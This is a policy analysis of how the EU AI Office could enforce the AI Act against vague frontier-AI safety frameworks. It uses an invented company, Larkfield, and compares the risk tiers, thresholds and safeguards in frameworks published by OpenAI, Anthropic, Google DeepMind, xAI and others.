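The commitments must be to "implement mitigation measures to address a systemic risk". A promise only to improve the framework's wording might not qualify, so Larkfield and the AI Office would be sensible to link each tier to particular safeguards.

The drawback is that Larkfield has to make the offer. The AI Office can reject a weak offer, but it can't impose its own version under Article 93(3). The Office's bargaining power depends on whether Larkfield believes the Commission would otherwise restrict L1 or fine the company.

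The law is also less clear than it could be about broken commitments. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but a commitment is something the provider has offered. The implementing regulation gives the Commission a safer option, which is to reopen proceedings that it had closed. It may do the same if it closed a case on the basis of misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. It could then pursue the original breach of Article 55. (The same provision refers to "measures requested" under Article 93(3), which deals only with commitments. The drafters probably meant Article 93(1).)

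### Fines

The most direct way to punish Larkfield for a poor framework is a fine for breaching Article 55. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine when a provider has intentionally or negligently:

- (a) infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- (b) left a request for information unanswered or given a faulty answer;
- (c) not taken a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
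- (d) denied the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 55 falls under point (a), so the omission in Article 93 doesn't get in the way.

The Commission would open proceedings, send Larkfield its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply before deciding. Faisal (2026) reported in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Commission was preparing to open the first such proceedings, against those two companies, in December 2026 or January 2027.

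Since departing from the Code isn't in itself a breach, the Commission would have to show that Larkfield had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Larkfield could argue that it did both in practice, and point to thorough tests and strong safeguards in its Model Report. This defence would be much weaker if the Model Report concluded that L1 "does not give significant help to malicious actors" without explaining how much help would be significant, because the undefined tier would then leave Larkfield's whole case for releasing L1 without a clear basis.

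The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million)

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. Companies with a lower turnover face the fixed maximum of €15 million, which can be much more than 3% of their turnover.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
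|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

With a turnover of €20 billion, Larkfield could face a fine of up to €600 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and must be proportionate. Larkfield should face a far smaller fine for a vague tier that it corrected within weeks than for one that it defended for two years and used to justify releasing a dangerous model. Article 101 doesn't specify whether the Commission could impose the maximum fine twice on a company that has both breached Article 55 and misled the Commission.

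Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company but not order changes to its framework, so Larkfield could in theory pay the fine and keep its tiers as they are. It would then still be in breach, and the Commission could bring another case. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but only in the rule on setting amounts. It doesn't give the Commission the power to impose them.

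When setting a fine, the Commission must take account of any commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. The AI Act doesn't specify whether these commitments should lower or raise the fine. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the Commission has indicated it can treat adherence to the Code favourably, but that all penalties come from the AI Act itself, so there is no separate fine for breaking the Code.

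Larkfield could ask for credit for the parts of the Code it followed, such as sending in its framework on time, but it could hardly ask for any for its tiers. Having signed the Code might even count against it there, because the Commission has to show that a breach was at least negligent, and Larkfield had expressly committed to making its tiers measurable. A company that never signed couldn't cite adherence to the Code in its defence, but it also wouldn't have made that commitment.

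## By what yardsticks could a framework be found too vague?

The Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 of the AI Act, but not for departing from the voluntary Code. The AI Office therefore has to show that a vague framework amounts to a failure to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code gives a presumption of conformity with the Act, but Article 55(2) grants that presumption only for compliance with European harmonised standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is closer to the law in concluding that the Code "cannot discharge a duty".

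### From a vague framework to a breach of Article 55

Larkfield, the invented signatory, has a biological tier that reads "the model gives significant help to malicious actors". After it releases L1, the Commission could argue as follows:

1. Article 55(1)(b) requires Larkfield to assess and mitigate systemic risks.
2. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so Larkfield has to form a view of both.
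3. Larkfield can't act on that view unless it can tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one.
4. Larkfield chose to demonstrate compliance through the Code, which requires the framework to contain that criterion, but the framework offers only "significant help".
5. When the Commission requests Larkfield's internal records, they contain no better criterion.
6. Larkfield therefore released L1 without properly assessing its biological risk. It was at least negligent, because it had committed to measurable tiers.

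The claim that an assessment needs a criterion is the legally weakest part of the argument. Article 55 doesn't mention one, and Larkfield could argue that its experts judge each model on its merits. The Commission could reply that experts still need a question to answer. If two of them could read the same trial results and disagree about whether L1 had reached the tier, Larkfield could not use their assessment to determine which safeguards it needed.

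Larkfield could also argue that it has a duty to assess risks, not to write about them well. Points (a) and (c) of Article 55(1) expressly require documentation of adversarial testing and serious incidents, but point (b) does not expressly require any. The Commission's best answer is Article 56(2), which Osborne Clarke reproduces. It says codes should cover the assessment and management of systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", as part of the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. But this probably isn't enough to justify a fine for poor drafting when the company's practice is sound.

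The case therefore depends heavily on Larkfield's internal records. If its staff used a clear threshold but left it out of the framework, Larkfield has departed from the Code but probably hasn't breached Article 55(1)(b).

The Commission should also choose carefully which part of the Code to cite. Samwald and colleagues give Article 55(1) as the legal basis for both Commitment 1, on the framework, and Commitment 4, on acceptance criteria. They also cite Article 56(5), which concerns signatories' reports to the AI Office, for Commitment 1 only. A case based on Commitment 1 would let Larkfield present the problem as a reporting failure, whereas a case based on Commitment 4, with the framework as evidence, would directly address how Larkfield decides whether a risk is acceptable.

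The Commission might try to make Larkfield prove its own compliance. Under Article 55(2), a provider that doesn't adhere to "an approved code of practice" must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. But the article has no rule on whether a signatory that misses one measure still adheres to the Code. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes but left the word "approved" in Article 55(2), where it presumably now refers to a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Given these uncertainties, the Commission would be safer gathering its own evidence of a breach.

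### Yardsticks in the Act and the Code

The text of Article 55 is the easiest yardstick to defend in court, because it is the law. It covers risks from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use, so an official could object to a framework that covers customers' use of a model but ignores the company's own use of it during development. The article is little help against vagueness, however, because it does not specify how much detail a framework needs beyond a promise to "assess biological risk and apply suitable safeguards", which more or less repeats the company's legal duty.

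The Code's list of required elements is more useful. An official can check within an hour or two whether a framework has tiers for all four specified risks, forecasts, trigger points and a process for updates. If one is missing, the company can hardly dispute it. But a company can include every element without saying anything specific, since even "significant help" would count as a tier.

The Code could have included a stricter checklist. Article 56(4) provides for key performance indicators "as appropriate", but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them, and the final Safety and Security chapter has none.

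The justification requirement in Measure 4.1 is a better test for empty sentences. A company must justify how using its tiers "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. "We chose this tier because it reflects a significant level of risk" only restates the tier. A real justification ties the tier to a claim that could turn out to be false, such as one about how much novices can already achieve with a search engine. If that claim no longer holds, the company has to reconsider the tier.

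The Code doesn't define an adequate justification, though. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies can therefore comply while disclosing little, and that they often present value judgements as technical choices. In one of her examples, OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do and counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was capable but unwilling. OpenAI chose to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible and notes that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but OpenAI didn't identify it as a value judgement in the document. Officials who check only the reasons a company gives will miss the choices it doesn't explain.

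Measurability, which Measure 4.1 requires of tiers, is probably the strongest yardstick against vague wording. The AI Office can give two qualified people the same test results and ask each whether the model has reached the tier. If they can't agree because the tier is undefined, it isn't measurable. Larkfield might point out that Measure 3.4 allows qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical", but that measure covers estimates of probability and severity, not the definition of tiers. A tier doesn't have to be a number, but it needs a procedure for deciding whether a model has reached it. The AI Office can't use this yardstick to detect a tier that is clear but far too high.

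### "State of the art" as a test

A framework must be state of the art when the company writes it, and Measure 1.3 requires updates to keep it so. A framework can therefore become too vague even if its text stays the same. In 2025 a company might reasonably have defined a biological tier by a written test of laboratory knowledge. By 2027 it might need a trial with novices, because researchers have shown that such trials are feasible. GovAI, a research organisation, lists on its website a February 2026 paper that measured how mid-2025 models affected novices' performance in biology.

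To use this test, the AI Office would have to identify a better method and show that the company could have used it. Measure 10.1 helps, because a company that relies on a best-practice or state-of-the-art process must keep a justification for that choice and give it to the Office on request. If nothing in Larkfield's records suggests that anyone considered novice trials, its claim to be at the forefront looks weak.

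Proving where the forefront lies is harder. The Office would need evidence from researchers, independent evaluators or its own contractors, because the Code places the state of the art beyond best practice and what the industry accepts can't settle the matter. Larkfield could find experts who disagree with that evidence. The Code makes an exception where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, and it gives credit for alternative methods that work equally well at lower cost.

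Article 55 itself mentions the state of the art only in point (a), on the protocols and tools for evaluating models. The Commission therefore has a stronger case if a vague tier has led to poor testing. For example, if Larkfield never ran a novice trial because "significant help" didn't require one, the Commission could allege a breach of point (a) as well as point (b). If a company's tests are excellent and its framework's only flaw is being less advanced than it could be, the framework at most falls short of the Code.

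### The company's own assessment and those of its competitors

A signatory's yearly assessment of its own framework could be very useful evidence. It must address whether the company's processes and measures are "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risks. If Larkfield's internal auditors wrote in May 2028 that staff couldn't agree on the meaning of "significant help", and management left the tier unchanged, the Commission would find it much easier to prove negligence.

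However, companies are unlikely to judge their own work harshly, especially once they know that the AI Office may request the results. The first assessment also isn't normally due until a year after release. It's therefore best to treat a company's self-assessment as strong evidence if it is critical, but only weak evidence if it is favourable.

Comparing signatories' frameworks gives the AI Office a standard that the company being assessed didn't set. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this kind of comparison with public documents, collecting excerpts from leading companies' published policies for each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. The Office can do the same with the unredacted frameworks. If five companies define a measurable tier for harmful manipulation and Larkfield doesn't, Larkfield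 can hardly claim that defining one is impossible.

Comparing companies' frameworks fails when every company is vague, and it could lower standards if officials started to treat the average as good enough. It's also difficult where companies measure different things. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological evaluations vary too much for easy comparison. The Office may also be unable, for confidentiality reasons, to show Larkfield the competitor's framework that made Larkfield's look weak.

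### Commission guidance and the study of Commitment 8

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models mainly explain which models and companies the duties cover. An official could use them to answer a company that denies having a model with systemic risk, but not to decide whether the company's tiers are precise enough. The guidelines are non-binding, so the Commission can revise them without involving anyone else. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point and proposes a change that would cover a protein-biology model.

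The AI Office could still clarify what "measurable" means for tiers by issuing guidance, without amending the Code. Under recital (i) of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories accept that the chapter should be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act.

In October 2026, the European Commission published a study of Commitment 8, on responsibility for managing risk, that offers a good method for such guidance. The study analyses the text's ordinary meaning (literal interpretation), the surrounding provisions and related law (systematic interpretation), and the rule's purpose (teleological interpretation). It also applies the principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (preferring a reading that gives a rule practical effect). It then compares the results with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed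 checklist for Measure 8.1.

The same method works well for "measurable" in Measure 4.1. Literally, a tier is measurable if measurement can show whether a model has reached it. The surrounding provisions support this reading. Larkfield must forecast when its models will pass the next tier and leave a safety margin below it, and both require knowing where the tier is. The purpose of a tier is to trigger safeguards in time. *Effet utile* counts against treating every phrase as measurable, because the word would then add nothing. Proportionality allows a rougher definition for a tier that is years away than for one that the next model may reach.

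A checklist for a single tier might then contain these questions:

- Which capability defines the tier?
- Which test measures it, on which version of the model and with which tools?
- Which result counts as reaching the tier, and at what lower result does the company act?
- Who decides, and where do they record the reasons?
- Which safeguards must work before the company proceeds?
- Why is the risk acceptable just below the tier?

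The Commission appears to have published no equivalent study of Commitment 1 or 4. The six external reports that the European Commission (2025) collected cover scientific questions such as compute thresholds, modified models and safety benchmarks. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The closest equivalent is GovAI's paper on biological risks, which makes nine recommendations on how companies can meet the Code's general requirements. One of its priorities is to map each capability threshold to a named response. However, outside experts wrote the paper, and it covers only one of the four specified risks.

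### Two versions of one clause

Suppose Larkfield is drafting its next tier for cyber offence. The vague version reads:

> If a model shows advanced offensive cyber capabilities, we will apply enhanced safeguards that are proportionate to the risk.

The specific version reads:

> A model reaches this tier when, with its safeguards off, it completes at least three of ten simulated attacks on company networks without human help. We act once it completes two. Before anyone outside Larkfield can use such a model, we will limit its cyber functions to vetted customers and have an outside team test the safeguards for two weeks. The chief risk officer decides whether a model has reached the tier. We set the threshold at three because a model that completes fewer attacks gives criminals little beyond what existing hacking tools already provide.

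| Yardstick | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Words of Article 55 | Probably passes | Passes |
| Required elements | Passes a quick check | Passes |
| Justification | Fails, because it gives no reason | Passes if the claim about hacking tools is true |
| Measurable tier | Fails, because it has no test or result | Passes |
| State of the art | Probably fails | Depends on whether better tests exist |
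| Larkfield's own assessment | May record staff disagreement about "advanced" | Can compare test results with the tier |
| Other signatories | Fails only if others are more specific | Shows whether Larkfield's limit is unusually high |
| Current Commission guidance | No direct answer | No direct answer |

The specific version could still be dangerous. If the ten attacks are very difficult, a model that completes only one might already be able to shut down a hospital. But the AI Office could find that problem by examining the attacks, and then challenge Larkfield's reason for choosing three. The vague version gives the Office nothing to examine. Clear wording is therefore necessary for an adequate framework but not sufficient.

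### Three objections from a company's lawyer

Larkfield's lawyer might start with the Code's wording, which requires only a "high-level description" of processes and safeguards. This is a good defence of a brief account of the safeguards, but it is weaker for a brief account of the tier, because the requirement to describe and justify acceptance criteria does not include the words "high-level". Larkfield can fairly note that the Code requires a "detailed" justification in a Model Report but not in a framework. It may therefore keep its reasons short, but it still has to give some. The Code also makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk, so brevity is harder to defend for a tier that the next model may reach.

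The lawyer could also argue that a company must be able to work out in advance what it can be fined for. "Assess and mitigate" is very broad, and the Commission has never published a minimum level of precision. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that specific rules for a fast-moving technology soon become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance means. It also suggests that the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. Larkfield knew from July 2025 that tiers had to be measurable, so it can't claim surprise about that. It would have a much better argument against a fine for falling behind the state of the art if nobody had told it what the state of the art was. The Commission could largely remove this problem by explaining the defect in writing and giving Larkfield time to fix it before opening a case.

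The scientific objection is more serious. A company might reasonably worry that a precise threshold would look more scientific than it is. A study of safety benchmarks from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes evaluating systemic risks as a complex challenge that goes beyond traditional capability tests. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk of biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to making them.

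But a tier is a rule for deciding when to act, and a company can set one without knowing exactly how much harm a model would cause. Speed limits work the same way. The safety margin allows for the uncertainty. In the cyber example, suppose a model has a true success rate of 30% on attacks of this kind, and the attempts are independent. It would complete fewer than three of the ten about 38% of the time, so a single round of tests would often miss a model that is right at the limit. If Larkfield acted at two successes instead, the chance of missing the model would fall to about 15%, and if it used 40 attacks and acted at eight, to about 6%.

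When Larkfield can't justify a number, it can be specific about the procedure instead. It could state which experts will judge the results, what evidence they must consider and what happens if they disagree.

The AI Office is also paying for better tests. It has chosen SecureBio to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI that also includes GovAI (SecureBio, 2026). These evaluations could give companies a common method to base their tiers on, although they won't determine how much risk is acceptable.

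### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

The specific version of the cyber clause exposes Larkfield to more legal risk than the vague one. If the outside team tests the safeguards for nine days instead of two weeks, Larkfield has broken its own framework, whereas almost nothing it does could clearly break a promise to apply "enhanced safeguards". Because the Commission focuses on adherence when supervising signatories, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise as little as possible.

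A simple calculation shows when this advice makes financial sense. Let *p* be the chance that the Office penalises a company for breaking a specific promise, and *S* the cost if it does. Let *q* be the chance that it penalises a vague framework, and *V* the cost of that. A company that cares only about penalties will choose vague wording when

*q* × *V* < *p* × *S*

If *p* is 10%, *q* is 2% and the cost is €50 million in either case (all invented figures), the specific framework has an expected cost of €5 million and the vague one €1 million. The company would prefer the specific framework only if the Office penalised vague ones more than 10% of the time.

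Companies have an incentive to write vague frameworks, and the Office would strengthen it by checking adherence strictly while accepting almost any framework as adequate. Companies also have reasons to be specific. Their staff need rules they can apply, and a clear framework can reassure customers. The Code also makes specific promises less risky by letting a company change one openly, with a changelog, before breaking it.

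A minimum content requirement would address much of this objection. If companies had to answer all six checklist questions in their frameworks, they could no longer protect themselves by leaving out the test or the result. Measure 4.1 already partly does this by requiring measurable tiers, so the AI Office mainly needs to explain and enforce that requirement.

Companies could still make specific promises that are easy to keep. Larkfield might set its cyber tier at nine of ten attacks instead of three. No content requirement can prevent that by itself, so the Office would still have to test the justification for a limit and compare the limit with those of other companies. It should also be more lenient about minor departures that a company records, explains and corrects. That would make specific promises less risky for companies without excusing one that ignores its tier to launch a dangerous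 model.

Martino Lena proposes a lighter requirement for the next revision of the Code. The AI Office would maintain a public list of the points where companies make value judgements, and each company would explain its choice at each one. Companies would remain free to choose, because she considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic. This would make frameworks much easier to compare, but Larkfield could meet the requirement by explaining why it prefers an undefined tier. Preventing that would take a rule on minimum content.

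Guidance on Measure 4.1 is the quickest way to introduce such a rule. Revising the Code would give the rule a firmer basis but would take longer, and signatories could withdraw. Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt binding common rules if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. That would settle the legal status of the minimum content, but the Office would first have to abandon its position that the Code is adequate.

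## How specific are the frameworks that signatories have published?

Signatories' public frameworks are fairly clear about which risks they cover, but much less clear about which test results would put a model in a higher risk tier and which safeguards would follow. Researchers who scored frameworks in 2025 and 2026 found this weakness even at the highest-scoring companies. However, the AI Office receives fuller versions, which may fill some of these gaps.

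### What the scoring studies found

The number of AI companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Judged only by the topics they cover, these frameworks look fairly complete. The research organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that all 12 have provisions on accountability and updates, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

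The results are much worse when researchers judge how much each provision commits the company to. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for this in 2024, with seven criteria and grades from A to F, but didn't apply it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. The overall score gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

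The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

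The table shows the results for seven signatories. Of the areas Stelling and colleagues use, "risk analysis and evaluation" is the closest to the Code's rules on risk tiers.

| Signatory | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Risk analysis and evaluation (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
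| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |
| Mistral | No framework to score | No framework to score | F |

Anthropic leads overall because of governance and risk treatment, but it does no better than Google or xAI on risk analysis and evaluation. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

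Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the industry's best provision on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The AI Office could therefore cite competitors' frameworks when pressing a company to improve its governance, where the median score is just 20%. Those frameworks would be much less useful for risk tiers, because no company has published a really good example.

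None of these scores measures compliance with the Code. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard, and they assessed whether a framework contains a commitment without judging the commitment's quality, so a company could score well for a clear threshold that is far too high. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic adopt quantitative thresholds, but the Code only requires measurable ones.

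The two studies also aren't fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators and evidence the institute used in its own grading sheets. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third in the study.

Some of the assessed documents are now out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. The institute graded OpenAI on its April 2025 framework and xAI on its August 2025 framework, and both companies have since published newer ones.

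### Five signatories on biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons are a good test of how specific the frameworks are, because companies have worked on this risk for longer than on most others. The table below compares one tier from each company. The OpenAI entry comes from the company's own text. The others follow the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, except for the words quoted from xAI.

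| Signatory and document | Tier | Safeguard it triggers | Discretion the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 28 May 2026 | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | "Appropriate safety mitigations", with no list for each tier | A "holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached the tier |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework*, March 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The model helps produce weapons of a kind that already exists | Maintain or improve the current "ASL-3" package of security and misuse protections | Anthropic weighs the scale and probability of the remaining harm |
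| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, 17 April 2026 | The model gives enough help to create a risk of severe harm | A recommended security level, misuse safeguards and a written safety case | Google decides what counts as severe and which safeguards suffice |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework*, 20 August 2025 | No capability tier, but a maximum score on a test of restricted questions | None tied to the score | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" |
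| Mistral | No public framework by June 2026 | None published | Not known |

OpenAI's definition is the most informative of these. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and sets the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for comparison. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with whatever else was on the market, the threshold for the tier would rise every time a competitor released a more dangerous model.

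But OpenAI doesn't explain how much assistance is "meaningful", which leaves the same gap as "significant help" in the Larkfield example. OpenAI does write that it decided in advance what test performance would indicate that a model had reached a threshold, so it may well have a number that it hasn't published.

The companies also don't seem to be testing their tiers in the most direct way. A tier about what novices can do is difficult to check without testing novices, but the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a trial with human participants on the flagship model that the index assessed.

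Anthropic's safeguard is easier to identify than OpenAI's because ASL-3 is an existing, named set of protections. However, Anthropic's policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry than the one Anthropic commits to meeting. Under the stricter standard, a developer would have to argue convincingly that its models don't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The AI Office could reasonably ask Anthropic why it doesn't apply that standard to its own models now.

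Mistral was one of six companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework but hadn't done so when Stelling and colleagues wrote their study. The Code doesn't always require a public summary, so the absence of a public document isn't good evidence of whether any framework that Mistral has given the AI Office is better or worse than its competitors'.

### Numbers that decide very little

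OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to harm above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage when they define systemic risk. These figures closely follow the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. They help to determine which risks a framework covers, but an evaluator can't use them to judge whether a particular model is safe to release. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two documents serve different purposes, but the gap shows that an evaluator can learn little about a company's decisions from such a number.

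xAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk is more useful, since the company can run a test and compare the score with a limit. The test uses both harmless and restricted questions, and xAI developed it with SecureBio. However, the threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. A good score may only mean that the filters caught the questions on the test, and doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around them. The Code requires tiers based on capabilities partly for this reason.

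The institute also found that xAI doesn't link its thresholds to particular threat scenarios or safeguards. One reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This probably explains why, in Stelling and colleagues' study, xAI matches Anthropic on risk analysis and evaluation but scores only 5% on risk treatment.

xAI's earlier draft had contained specific capability thresholds that the August 2025 version left out, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Whatever xAI's reason for removing them, outsiders could no longer use them to argue that the company had crossed its own line.

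Google's security levels are also less precise than they look. Google takes them from a framework by the research organisation RAND and recommends level "SL2+" for its biological, cyber and manipulation tiers. But it adopts only RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures RAND lists for each level, so two security engineers could disagree about whether Google had reached SL2+.

The AI Office could look at Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, for a better use of numbers. For two of its three cyber outcomes, Meta first gives a model a set of simple challenges. If the model scores below a set level, Meta rates it as moderate risk or lower. If it scores above that level, Meta gives it harder tests. The institute's reviewers complained that Meta doesn't disclose thresholds, and it publishes no specific ones for biological and chemical risks. Even so, its staged approach shows that a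 company can connect a score to a next step.

### Vague wording with a real process behind it

A vaguely worded tier can still change what a company does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define their biological tiers mainly in words. According to Bengio and colleagues, all three applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help create biological weapons. OpenAI writes in its 2026 framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This provides a safety margin, but OpenAI still decides when it has ruled the danger out.

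The process behind the *Preparedness Framework* is also fairly concrete:

1. Staff run automated tests, and sometimes deeper ones such as expert red-teaming.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold.
4. Staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and how well they work.
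5. The group reviews whether those protections are enough.

OpenAI's leadership can override the group, which the institute's reviewers criticised. But the process produces documents that the Commission can request. An official could check these two reports for what "meaningful" assistance meant for a particular model.

Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its risks and safeguards with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, Anthropic specifies that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors, must explicitly approve the decision. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its most serious tiers to warn it before a model reaches them. However, the institute found it unclear which body at Google could stop a release without executives' agreement.

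These processes have some value because they make a company's judgement easier to trace and question. But they don't make a tier measurable, which the Code requires, and they depend on the company still following them under commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies no marks for internal audit.

### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have one document for regulators and another for their own approach, which is partly more ambitious. Anthropic (2026) describes its *Frontier Compliance Framework* as its means of complying with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. When it launched the compliance framework in December 2025, Anthropic presented it mainly as a response to SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California and the EU.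 None of the signatories in the comparison appears to have published a framework written only for the EU.

xAI has moved in the same direction. xAI (2025) replaced its August framework with one dated 30 December 2025, which it says complies with SB 53. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) credits the Code's Safety and Security chapter for some of its terminology. It still sorts dangerous behaviour into the three groups it used in August 2025: vulnerability to misuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and capabilities that can do harm as well as good.

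Regulation seems to have broadened what companies cover. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no thresholds for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, while its compliance framework has two tiers for each of the Code's four specified risks. OpenAI's newer framework also addresses all four, but it has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its work on this risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The Code makes no exception for this risk. Anthropic has two tiers for manipulation and Google has one. Both companies also treat these tiers as exploratory, but the tiers show that a company can at least attempt a definition.

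There is less evidence that regulation has made the frameworks more precise. OpenAI writes that it uses "measurable thresholds" for cyber offence. Its top tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. An evaluator could check whether a model had done this to one system, but would have to guess how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's public text also omits the safeguards for each tier and an estimate of when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached, both of which the Code requires in the full framework.

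Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. This is consistent with the worry that companies keep their most specific promises out of documents a regulator can enforce. But the voluntary policies are older, and companies may have written the compliance documents as shorter versions of them. Microsoft gives another reason for general wording. It wrote its February 2026 framework for "flexibility and durability", so that it could add better tests as the science improves.

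The voluntary policies are also more flexible in one respect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Its public framework for regulators contains no such clause. This omission is sensible because the Code requires each signatory to justify why its own model's risks are acceptable, and a competitor's conduct would be a weak justification.

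On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU's rules. It presented the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its explanation of how its practices align with the Code, and called for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

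The statement contains no new thresholds or test results and doesn't identify any practice that OpenAI changed because of the Code. Its most concrete example is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that helps legitimate defenders use OpenAI's models while aiming to limit misuse. The programme is a real safeguard, but the public framework doesn't mention it or connect it to a cyber tier. Someone who read only the framework would underestimate what OpenAI does and wouldn't know when OpenAI considers the programme necessary.

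### What outsiders can't see

Besides protecting trade secrets and security, companies have a legal reason to make their public frameworks vaguer than the ones they give the AI Office. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what counts as a violation. A careful lawyer might put a numerical threshold in the confidential EU version and leave it out of the public one.

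The AI Office can easily check whether OpenAI's full framework fills the gaps in the public text. If it defines "meaningful" assistance, lists safeguards for each tier and has tiers for harmful manipulation, the most serious criticisms of the public text no longer apply. If it has the same gaps, the AI Office has good grounds to object under the Code. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice.

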